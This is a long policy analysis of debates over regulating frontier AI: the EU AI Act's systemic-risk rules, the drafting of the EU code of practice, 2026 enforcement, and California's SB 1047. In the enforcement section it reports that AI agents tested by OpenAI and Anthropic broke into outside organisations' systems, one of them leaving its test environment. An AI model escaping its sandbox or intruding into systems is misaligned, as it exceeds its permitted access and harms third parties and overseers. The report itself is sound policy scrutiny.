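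The comparison with C holds for a skilled attacker, who gets a faster tool from either, but not for an unskilled one. C is no use to someone who cannot program, whereas a language model may write the program for them, and Mensch himself said that models work at a higher level of abstraction than C. Given results like RAND's, his remark about behaviour was defensible for the models then on sale. But it was a weak reason not to write rules for later models, and it is hard to reconcile with the letter he had signed in June, which called for enforced safety testing of new models.

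Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, had an obvious interest in the outcome. They feared that rules on foundation models would leave them further behind American and Chinese rivals, although the tiers would mainly have caught the leading, mostly non-European, developers. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, describes the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha. He also reports that O, who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022, was leading Mistral's lobbying as one of its co-founders. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told O in an online argument that former officeholders should stay out of politics on their old portfolio. In Washington, critics had accused the people who warned about AI of having something to sell. In Brussels the same suspicion fell on people who said that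 the models needed no law. (OpenAI, which did acknowledge the danger, was also lobbying in Brussels for lighter rules.)

The argument about competition could be right whoever made it, but Mistral's interest differed somewhat from the national interest. According to TIME, Mistral announced a deal in February 2024 to offer its models to Microsoft's customers in return for the use of Microsoft's computers.

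### The replies

Voss rejected the three governments' plan within days. He wrote that even a minimum standard for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which was "exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". He added, "We cannot close our eyes to the risks." The first point was more useful in a negotiation because, if the governments agreed that developers should disclose and test these things, the remaining disagreement was over whether anyone could force them to.

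Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for Parliament, were more guarded in public. Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" issue and said that Parliament wanted neither too much regulation nor too little. The dispute over the models was linked to others, above all the one over police use of facial recognition and similar technology in public places, and he said that the negotiators would have to solve them together.

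Researchers attacked self-regulation more directly. On 26 November, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, and colleagues wrote to Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. In AI4People's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), they argued that companies writing their own rules may put profits before public safety. They added that a company that spends money on a serious code loses out to one that risks a flimsy one, and that regulators have to supervise a patchwork if every company writes its own. They named bias, discrimination, privacy breaches and threats to national security as harms, but did not mention extinction.

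Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. He said the plan had no external check, which was a little unfair because the governments had suggested a body that "could" check the model cards. But they did not say that it would, and it would have had no penalties to impose. Bareis also quoted a letter in which AI experts told the German government that dropping foundation models would be "a historic failure".

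In Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, organisations including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights asked for clear duties on providers of general-purpose AI, so that smaller companies and users would not bear burdens better suited to the original developers. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank concerned with the most advanced models, similarly objected that the three governments' plan would apply the law to small businesses' everyday applications while letting a handful of large developers regulate themselves.

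According to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, wanted the EU to regulate foundation models. Few of those businesses would ever train such a model, but many would buy access to one and would prefer its developer to be responsible for its faults. The alliance's position was an effective answer to the competitiveness argument because it showed that European businesses had interests on both sides. The Mozilla Foundation proposed protecting smaller developers too, with tiered duties and waivers for cases such as a small company releasing an advanced open-source model.

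### What the compromise says

On 19 November, the Commission had proposed a compromise that dropped the term "foundation model", kept the tiers, and added model cards and codes of practice. The final trilogue began on 6 December, and on 8 December the negotiators reached a deal that followed this outline.

The Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All providers of such models have some duties under the Act, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have more. Point 65 of the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society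 as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is the part of the definition most relevant to the dispute over speculation. It means a company cannot dismiss a harm merely because it has never happened. The company can still argue that nobody could reasonably foresee the harm, because the evidence is missing or the mechanism is implausible.

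Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's and was close to the compute used to train models already on sale.

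A threshold like this lets regulators require a developer to look for dangers in a model without first proving that the model is dangerous. But it is crude, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. This is one reason Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology changes.

*Article 55* requires providers above the threshold to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and possible remedies to the authorities without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. These duties extend to risks that stem from a model's development, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.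 The law therefore does not clearly cover dangers inside a laboratory that never releases its model.

The Act lists the dangers in Recital 110. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles that guide how courts read the law but impose no duties themselves. The list includes lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes discrimination, disinformation, threats to privacy, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The lawmakers wrote that "international approaches" had identified a need to pay attention to the weapons, hacking and loss of control, as well as to bias and disinformation. They did not rank the risks or give probabilities for them.

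The Act's definition of systemic risk can be read to cover the concerns of both groups that had asked for model rules, but it fits the catastrophic ones better. The definition requires a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Expert help with a weapon may well meet that test, but it is doubtful that repeating a slur or someone's phone number does, because a model far below the frontier can do that too. The later code of practice had to settle which systemic risks providers must assess.

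The three governments lost their main argument, since the Act regulates the technology as well as its applications, and does so in the two tiers they had opposed. The Act does provide for European technical standards, which they had supported, and their proposed codes of conduct became codes of practice. The governments had wanted a code in place of binding duties, but under Article 55 a provider may rely on a code only to show that it is meeting its legal duties until a European standard is available. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance.

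Parliament lost the term "foundation model" and its equal duties for all developers, and some supporters thought it had conceded too much. Five days after the deal, Verfassungsblog (2023) published a complaint that safeguards against misuse, including aiding biological and chemical terrorism, should have applied to every foundation model. A model just under the threshold may be nearly as useful to a terrorist as one just over it. The Commission can designate a smaller model, but only after someone notices what it can do.

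Start-ups had feared that the Act would "kill" them. In March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but he told Bertuzzi (2025) that regulation was "in a workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem. Article 55 did not take effect until 2 August 2025.

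## The EU code of practice, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions both public security and fundamental rights, so developers of the most capable models needed to know whether to test for help with biological weapons, for discrimination, or for both. The Act left such details to a code of practice, which independent experts began drafting in October 2024. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the finished code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which its drafters assumed would mean 5 to 15 companies.

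### From six risks to four

The chairs of the drafting groups, who included Yoshua Bengio, published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) in November 2024. It listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could add others, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. The chairs had not decided what to do about AI-generated sexual images of children, or of adults who had not consented, and asked for comments.

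The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, listed five categories of risk. The drafters merged automated research into a category called "loss of human oversight" and kept discrimination, giving the example of a model that passes an illegal bias on to many products built on it. They put privacy and sexual images on a second list, which signatories committed to consider when looking for further risks.

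This draft also gave the drafters' criteria for choosing risks. They looked for harms that could happen quickly, set off other harms, be hard to reverse, or come from a small number of people. They also considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, and whether a developer could assess it with methods that existed or that someone could reasonably develop. That last condition should have excluded anything too speculative to test, although "could reasonably develop" can be interpreted broadly.

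The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the main list to an optional one. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, quote the optional list, which included privacy, sexual images and freedom of expression. It also included major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, so the drafters were not simply separating present harms from future ones. Discrimination was the only fundamental-rights risk removed from the main list, although critics often said that the draft had downgraded fundamental rights in general. Privacy and sexual images had never been on the main list, but signatories were no longer committed to considering those either.

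The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for someone to develop a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
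- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The drafters say they chose these four risks by considering each risk's nature and sources and the approaches taken internationally. Beyond the conditions in the Act's definition, the case for including a risk is stronger if it develops quickly, cannot be reversed or grows with a model's capabilities. The chapter does not explain how each of the four qualifies.

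The final text also partly reversed the March change. Signatories must compile a list of other risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy and sexual images. They have to assess a listed risk in full only if they themselves conclude that it is systemic. To qualify, it must be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

### What a signatory has to do about an uncertain risk

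Before releasing a model, the company writes scenarios of how the model could contribute to, for example, a biological weapons attack. It tests the model, normally brings in independent evaluators to test it as well, and then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and say when it expects a future model to exceed the highest level its models have reached. If the risk is not acceptable after allowing a safety margin, the company must not go ahead until it has fixed the problem.

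The safety chapter requires companies to estimate these probabilities, which offers little comfort to sceptics who think that nobody can. However, the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", so companies can comply even where data is poor, though they could also do so without learning much.

The drafters addressed the lack of data through the chapter's precautionary principle. Under it, signatories accept that where science does not yet permit a complete assessment, they should consider the current direction of AI research when identifying risks. The first draft went further and proposed stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm", under which a developer would have to either reduce such a risk or robustly demonstrate that the harm was extremely unlikely. Oliver and colleagues wanted developers to share the burden of proof, which opponents of safety rules usually place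 on the people who warn of a harm.

### "Speculative" as a human-rights complaint

Some critics who called the listed risks speculative wanted more regulation of models. CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote that the first draft was "treating speculative risks as a higher priority than actual risks". It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added significantly to the risk of cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It therefore argued that developers with limited money would do better to spend it on bias, which researchers had already measured in existing models. CDT Europe asked the drafters to broaden the discrimination category, add privacy and sexual images, and order the list from least to most speculative, but it did not ask them to remove weapons of mass destruction.

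CDT Europe cited Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues to support its claim that evidence was lacking, but they had called the research insufficient, which is not the same as finding little added risk. CDT Europe's argument about bias was stronger because it did not depend on a forecast.

The third draft narrowed the range of systemic risks that developers had to assess. On 25 March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They argued that the developer of a model classed as posing systemic risk must assess every systemic risk the model presents, including risks to fundamental rights, and that a code of practice cannot narrow what the legislators agreed.

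A coalition that included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's charity 5Rights argued in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that if a risk is optional, outside assessors will not look at it unless the developer has selected it, and companies that build on the model may not be told about it. David Evan Harris signed the letter. He had earlier told the Senate that he and people worried about extinction wanted many of the same measures.

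### The drafters' reasons

The drafters argued that other laws dealt better with the optional risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) found gaps in those laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses do not automatically apply to a product just because it contains a powerful model. Where they do apply, the company selling the product has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by supplying information. The company may be unable to remove bias that is in the model, as Gebru and colleagues had argued in 2023.

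The drafters' legal argument was stronger. They said the Act's definition requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that discrimination is not. CDT replied with research showing that larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. This suggests that some bias grows with capability, but doesn't show that the bias is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Benifei, Voss and their colleagues could point out that the same definition names fundamental rights, but it names them as something a risk might affect and doesn't say that every risk to them qualifies.

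Supporters of the third draft also had a reason unrelated to whether a risk was real. According to the coalition's letter, they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The coalition replied that almost none of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights, so the code would copy their omissions. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed corporate pressure, and reported that someone at a workshop on the code had talked about reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI.

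This comes closer than anything in the American hearings to supporting the claim that attention to catastrophe pushes out present harms, because discrimination, a documented harm, was removed from the list while weapons and loss of control stayed. But the first two drafts included all of them. The recorded reasons for the change are the legal definition, the existence of other laws and the wish to reduce companies' work. None of these requires catastrophic risks to displace discrimination.

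### The complaint from open developers

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, wanted a shorter list of compulsory risks. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its commentary on the third draft, the company accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers could measure and reduce. It thought the other three risks presented open developers with "an impossible challenge", because there was no scientific consensus on how to test for them. In its view, a large company could still produce results that looked relevant, but a small team relying on shared, published methods could not.

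Hugging Face suggested moving biological risks, manipulation and loss of control to the optional list, at least until a review two years later. On biology, it quoted a study that found no immediate risk from current language models and called for more work on how future ones could increase the risk. On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major role in online misinformation, and it complained that developers could define "harmful" for themselves. It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, and said the research cited for it came mainly from companies that profit when their models seem powerful.

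The study on biology only partly supports Hugging Face's argument, because the code also covers future models. The objection to including manipulation is harder to answer. If discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models, persuasion may not be either, and the drafters appear to have applied their test more strictly to discrimination than to persuasion.

In response to worries about small developers, the drafters said the rules would reach only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face did not believe this, because small teams were increasingly building state-of-the-art models. By July the chairs were worried too, and warned in a statement published with the final text that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the duties to the most advanced models. They also wanted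 the Commission to state that those duties cover only risks specific to frontier models, which would make their reading of the definition official policy.

### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed the code in the summer of 2025. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European companies that had worried most about rules for foundation models in 2023. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers biological weapons and loss of control. It turned down the parts about more familiar problems and called the copyright rules overreach.

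Meta refused to sign any part of the code, though the AI Act's own duties still apply to it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, and he predicted that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe. He did not argue that the listed risks were unreal. The civil-society groups, by contrast, said the code fell short of the Act. Both criticisms can be right, since a code can require too much testing for some risks and too little for others.

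### Enforcement in 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Its first test came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during testing. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) shows that the Commission was talking to both companies the day before its powers began. In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office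 had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) report a dispute over whether the Act applies at all. On one reading of its exemption for research and testing before release, the Act does not cover an agent that escapes from a test of an unreleased model, whatever the agent does next.

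Article 55, however, covers risks that stem from a model's development. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, though the legislators probably had planned trials in mind, and it may not help the company if the model was already on sale when the test took place. Both companies have also signed a code that commits them to managing risk throughout development and to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of its involvement. But the code is voluntary and cannot give the Commission a power that it lacks under the Act.

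The exemption makes sense for dangers that begin when customers get access to a model, since a terrorist cannot use a chatbot that nobody has released. Loss of control can begin earlier, so a gap before release matters most for the risk that Hugging Face placed closest to science fiction. Hugging Face itself was one of the organisations hacked, by an OpenAI agent that had left its test environment. The incident makes the comparison with science fiction harder to defend than it was in March 2025, although it does not show that people were unable to shut the agent down.

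Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

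## California's SB 1047: were the harms hypothetical?

In 2024 several opponents of SB 1047 wrote to California's lawmakers and governor that the dangers it addressed were imaginary. The three governments that fought the EU's rules for foundation models in 2023 had not made that claim. Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February, and the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. Resistance grew once it reached the Assembly. In July Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the fight between AI safety experts and venture capitalists was like the Jets against the Sharks, the gangs in *West Side Story*, and that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

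### What the bill required

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill and the committee's proposed amendments for a hearing on 18 June. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could change the computing thresholds but not the $100 million threshold. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told TIME that no existing system would qualify.

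"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that, acting on its own, did something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it. The definition covered other grave harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. An earlier version had exempted any harm that would not be significantly harder to cause without the model. The committee's staff thought this might exempt stabbings by an autonomous robot, because its creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it.

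Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to name the tests the developer would use and give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and add reasonable safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2028, it also needed a certificate from an outside auditor. Fines could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

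The committee deleted one provision that opponents had good reason to dislike. In the Senate's version, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The International Center for Law & Economics and other policy groups objected that the provision would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. This overstated the requirement, since the bill said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. But these groups criticized the bill's precautionary approach without calling the harms unreal.

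Wiener accepted further amendments in August. According to KQED, they removed the new division and stopped the state's attorney general from suing a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had occurred. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" and report publicly on safety. The change to lawsuits matters most to the dispute, because a company that was sure the harms would never happen now had less to fear from the attorney general, though it would still have had to pay for the testing.

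### Three letters against the bill

In a letter of 11 March about the Senate's version of the bill, Chamber of Progress followed its remark about "speculative fiction" by saying that the bill's nightmare scenarios had "no basis in reality". This is the strongest form of the claim that a harm has no evidence or mechanism behind it, and the letter offers nothing to support it. The footnotes are about the use of generative AI in government and the concentration of AI companies in a few states.

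The association also complained that developers would have to rule out dangers "before the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable". This is a different claim, that nobody can estimate the risk in advance. It undermines the first claim, because if nobody can know what a model will be able to do before it is trained, developers can't assume it will be harmless.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, was more careful. Her letter to Wiener of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) predates that month's amendments. In it she contrasted the bill's "hypothetical existential risks" with demonstrable ones, including misinformation, discrimination and job losses. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, but she did not say that there was no mechanism. She also wrote that the science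 of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers did not yet have standardised tests to confirm whether a system could cause a critical harm.

Lofgren was less strict about her own forecast. She warned that companies might leave California or withhold models there, and added, "This is not entirely speculative," citing Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe. One precedent from another jurisdiction is reasonable evidence for a forecast, but by that standard the 2022 experiment she did not mention, in which an AI system designed thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, is evidence too.

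In the third letter, sent after the August amendments, NetChoice (2024), Chamber of Progress and six other groups asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Under one heading, they called the harms "entirely theoretical" because there were no "real-world examples" of third parties misusing foundation models to cause mass casualties. That was true, and the harms were speculative in the simplest sense, that they had never happened. But the bill covered no model then in existence, so the models it did cover could not yet have caused any harm. The groups then made the stronger claim that research had shown language models to pose no existential threat.

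None of the three letters said that the people warning about AI stood to gain from being believed. Lofgren was confident of Wiener's good intentions, and the veto coalition said that supporters had amended the bill in good faith. Chamber of Progress suspected that the bill's "transparent aim" was to halt the development of large models, but it did not allege a financial motive.

Academic researchers made the point about estimation more forcefully than any of these letter writers did. In a statement quoted by CalChamber, the chamber of commerce's news service, researchers at seven University of California campuses and two other universities objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and called the bill's public benefits hypothetical. The second objection follows from the first, because forecasting the bill's benefits requires forecasting the harms it would prevent.

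### Lofgren's footnote

Lofgren cited a February 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues for her statement about scientific evidence. They studied the marginal risk of open models only, while SB 1047 covered both open and closed models. They compared open models with closed models as well as older tools, so an open model could have low marginal risk and still be dangerous if the closed models were dangerous too.

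Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing a threat:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies against these steps, one for each kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The study on biological weapons, by Gopal and others, clearly described the threat as an untrained person obtaining a virus that could start a pandemic, but it did not compare a model's help to what was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues said that a gap like this means a study does not, by itself, show that open models have added to the risk, but does not make the study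 wrong.

On biological weapons, the paper mostly reports a lack of evidence. It mentions two experiments, one by RAND, in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for an attack. Those results are evidence of low risk, but only for the models tested. The paper's own finding of low added risk concerns one kind of cyber misuse, the automated search for security flaws in software, and it says that malware needs a separate analysis. It excludes AI takeover in a footnote that calls such scenarios "speculative". Lofgren therefore used the paper against "existential" risks that it had not examined.

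She was still accurate in saying that there was little evidence, since Kapoor and colleagues had found little. They also gave policymakers advice close to hers, which was to reduce the uncertainty first and then consider intervening if the added risk is significant. Their paper supports her on present harms too, since they found that open models already posed a considerable added risk in one area, the making of sexual images of real people without their consent. But it does not support going from "little evidence" to "hypothetical", if "hypothetical" means unlikely.

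### The veto coalition's footnote

The veto coalition cited the "latest independent academic research" as concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills and so pose no existential threat. It was quoting the opening line of a University of Bath press release (2024). Researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt had studied "emergent abilities", meaning skills at tasks that a model has never come across. They ran thousands of experiments and found that memory, command of language, and the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt could explain what the models did. One of the researchers, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, concluded that the fear of larger models unexpectedly acquiring hazardous abilities was not valid, and that regulating on the basis of existential threats would be premature.

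This is positive evidence against a danger, which is more than Lofgren's source offers on biological weapons. But the coalition had just quoted the part of the bill about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the evidence concerns a different danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon will supply the instructions and examples, so a model that only follows instructions could suit that person very well. The coalition also left out the press release's statement that people can still misuse the technology, and the comment by Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

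The research does bear on another of the bill's harms, a model committing serious crimes on its own, but it predates OpenAI's o1, the model William Saunders warned the Senate about. The press release said language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. A month later, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason through problems step by step.

### A better argument from the same side

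Lofgren tried again on 19 August, after the amendments, in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly with Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) thanked Wiener for improving the bill but still found a "lack of evidentiary basis" for so restrictive a law. They complained that it put "speculative misuse" ahead of misuse that people could already demonstrate, such as scams. One footnote cites a 2023 paper which argued that sudden jumps in models' abilities are an illusion created by the way researchers score the tests. If that is right, abilities rise smoothly, which would make a dangerous ability easier to foresee but would not reduce the harm it could do.

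These opponents of SB 1047 were more persuasive when they proposed alternatives. To stop AI from helping people make weapons, they wanted federal rules on the physical tools required. They added that a California law could not stop a developer in another state from putting a capable model on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues give the first point some support. They suggest that information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack and that intervening at later steps may be more effective. A person can accept this and still think the risk is real. However, rules on physical tools would address only some of the harms the bill covered, since an attacker who shuts down a power grid with software needs no laboratory equipment.

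### The committee's case for acting early

Before either Lofgren or the veto coalition wrote, the Assembly committee's staff had already addressed the point that nothing had happened yet. They quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which warned that waiting "until concrete harms materialize" would almost certainly mean regulating too late. It argued that AI advances faster than policy, that a new system's abilities are hard to predict, and that models spread quickly. Chamber of Progress had cited the unpredictability of models in arguing against the bill.

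The staff acknowledged how little anyone knew. They wrote that it was "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. A model of that size might one day be able to, while models ten times larger "may end up being completely harmless". Their solution was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the computing thresholds as the science developed. This is a sensible way to write a law about a risk that nobody can yet measure, though it leaves companies less sure which of their future models the law will cover.

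The staff relied almost entirely on testimony as evidence of the danger. They opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They also quoted the 2023 call for a pause in training large models and the one-sentence statement on extinction signed by Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The analysis includes no results from tests of what models can do. The staff also presented the bill as a response to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Lofgren therefore had some excuse for calling the bill's concerns existential, even though its definition of critical harm started at $500 million in damage.

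At the end of the analysis, the Assembly staff listed 19 organisations that opposed the bill. Most were business associations, and a few, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, had no obvious stake in frontier AI. The staff quoted two of the opponents at length. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications, that the requirements were vague, and that developers would be liable for other people's misuse. Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Neither group disputed the danger in the quoted passages. The Assembly staff did not mention the "speculative fiction" charge, which the Senate's staff had quoted and answered.

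### The four professors

On 7 August 2024, the same day as Lofgren's first letter, Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig responded to investors who had said that the bill rested on "science fiction scenarios". In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they conceded that the "exact nature and timing" of the risks were uncertain, but called them "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary. They thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years.

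The four professors gave no probability and cited no experiment, so readers had to take "probable" on trust. They had some reason to, since three of the four were among the world's most eminent AI researchers. But whether a risk is significant enough to act on also depends on what the precautions cost. Suppose a developer spends $5 million on testing a model, and the testing lowers the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point. The expected saving is also $5 million, so the testing breaks even without counting any lives saved. If it lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a point, the expected saving is $50,000. The professors' conclusion therefore depends as much on their judgement that the bill was "remarkably light-touch" as on their judgement of the danger.

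They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable" for mitigating them, and if the risks were real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. The first argument holds for liability, and more strongly after the August amendments, when a company could expect a lawsuit only if a catastrophe happened. It does not hold for costs that arise whether or not anything goes wrong, such as lawyers and auditors, which Andrew Ng complained about to KQED.

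### Wiener's answers

On 1 July, Wiener had written to two of the bill's loudest critics, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), is mostly about what the bill said. Y Combinator had claimed, for example, that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, and he replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. In another correction, he wrongly said that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. The June text also allowed action against an imminent threat to public safety.

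He agreed with the sceptics about the risk from existing models. The threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He complained that neither firm had proposed another way to reduce the danger from larger models. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that protecting Californians was a "laudable goal" but that the bill would not achieve it.

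In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he wrote to Lofgren that the bill was not about "Terminator" risks. He named new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and called such risks "well-documented". He mainly cited press reports and official statements. An expert who had tested one model intensively said that such systems had improved within a year from "absolute crap" to "quite good". The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. OpenAI, Anthropic and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had all identified weapons as a potential threat.

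That is good evidence that informed people were worried and that models were improving, but "well-documented" is too strong. A newspaper quotation doesn't measure the risk, and a company can name a potential threat without showing that its model poses one. Esvelt was also a co-author of the study by Gopal and others that Kapoor and colleagues had found incomplete. In August 2024 neither Wiener nor Lofgren could point to a good estimate of how much the next generation of models would help an attacker. Lofgren saw this as a reason to wait, while Wiener saw it as a reason to require tests.

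Lofgren had objected that developers would need guidance that did not exist. Wiener pointed to a detailed draft that NIST had issued in July, and argued that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never pass anything. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply by the bill's supporters to a later letter from House Democrats, added that the bill required developers only to take reasonable care, not to follow NIST's guidance. Lofgren was right that the guidance was not final, but courts apply the reasonable care standard to many new technologies before anyone has written detailed rules for them.

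Wiener also listed nine bills on present harms that the legislature was considering that session, including election deepfakes, discrimination by automated decision tools and computer-generated child sexual abuse images. He noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills. The veto coalition told Newsom that the legislature had advanced a number of bills to hold people who misuse AI responsible. Lofgren was correct that SB 1047 did little about discrimination or deepfakes, but her opponents and allies agreed that other bills addressed those harms.

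Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September, and Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Most such data on unreleased models has to come from the companies that build them. The amended bill would have required those companies to report publicly, which Lofgren and Eshoo had welcomed in August because it would shed light on the systems' "true risks".

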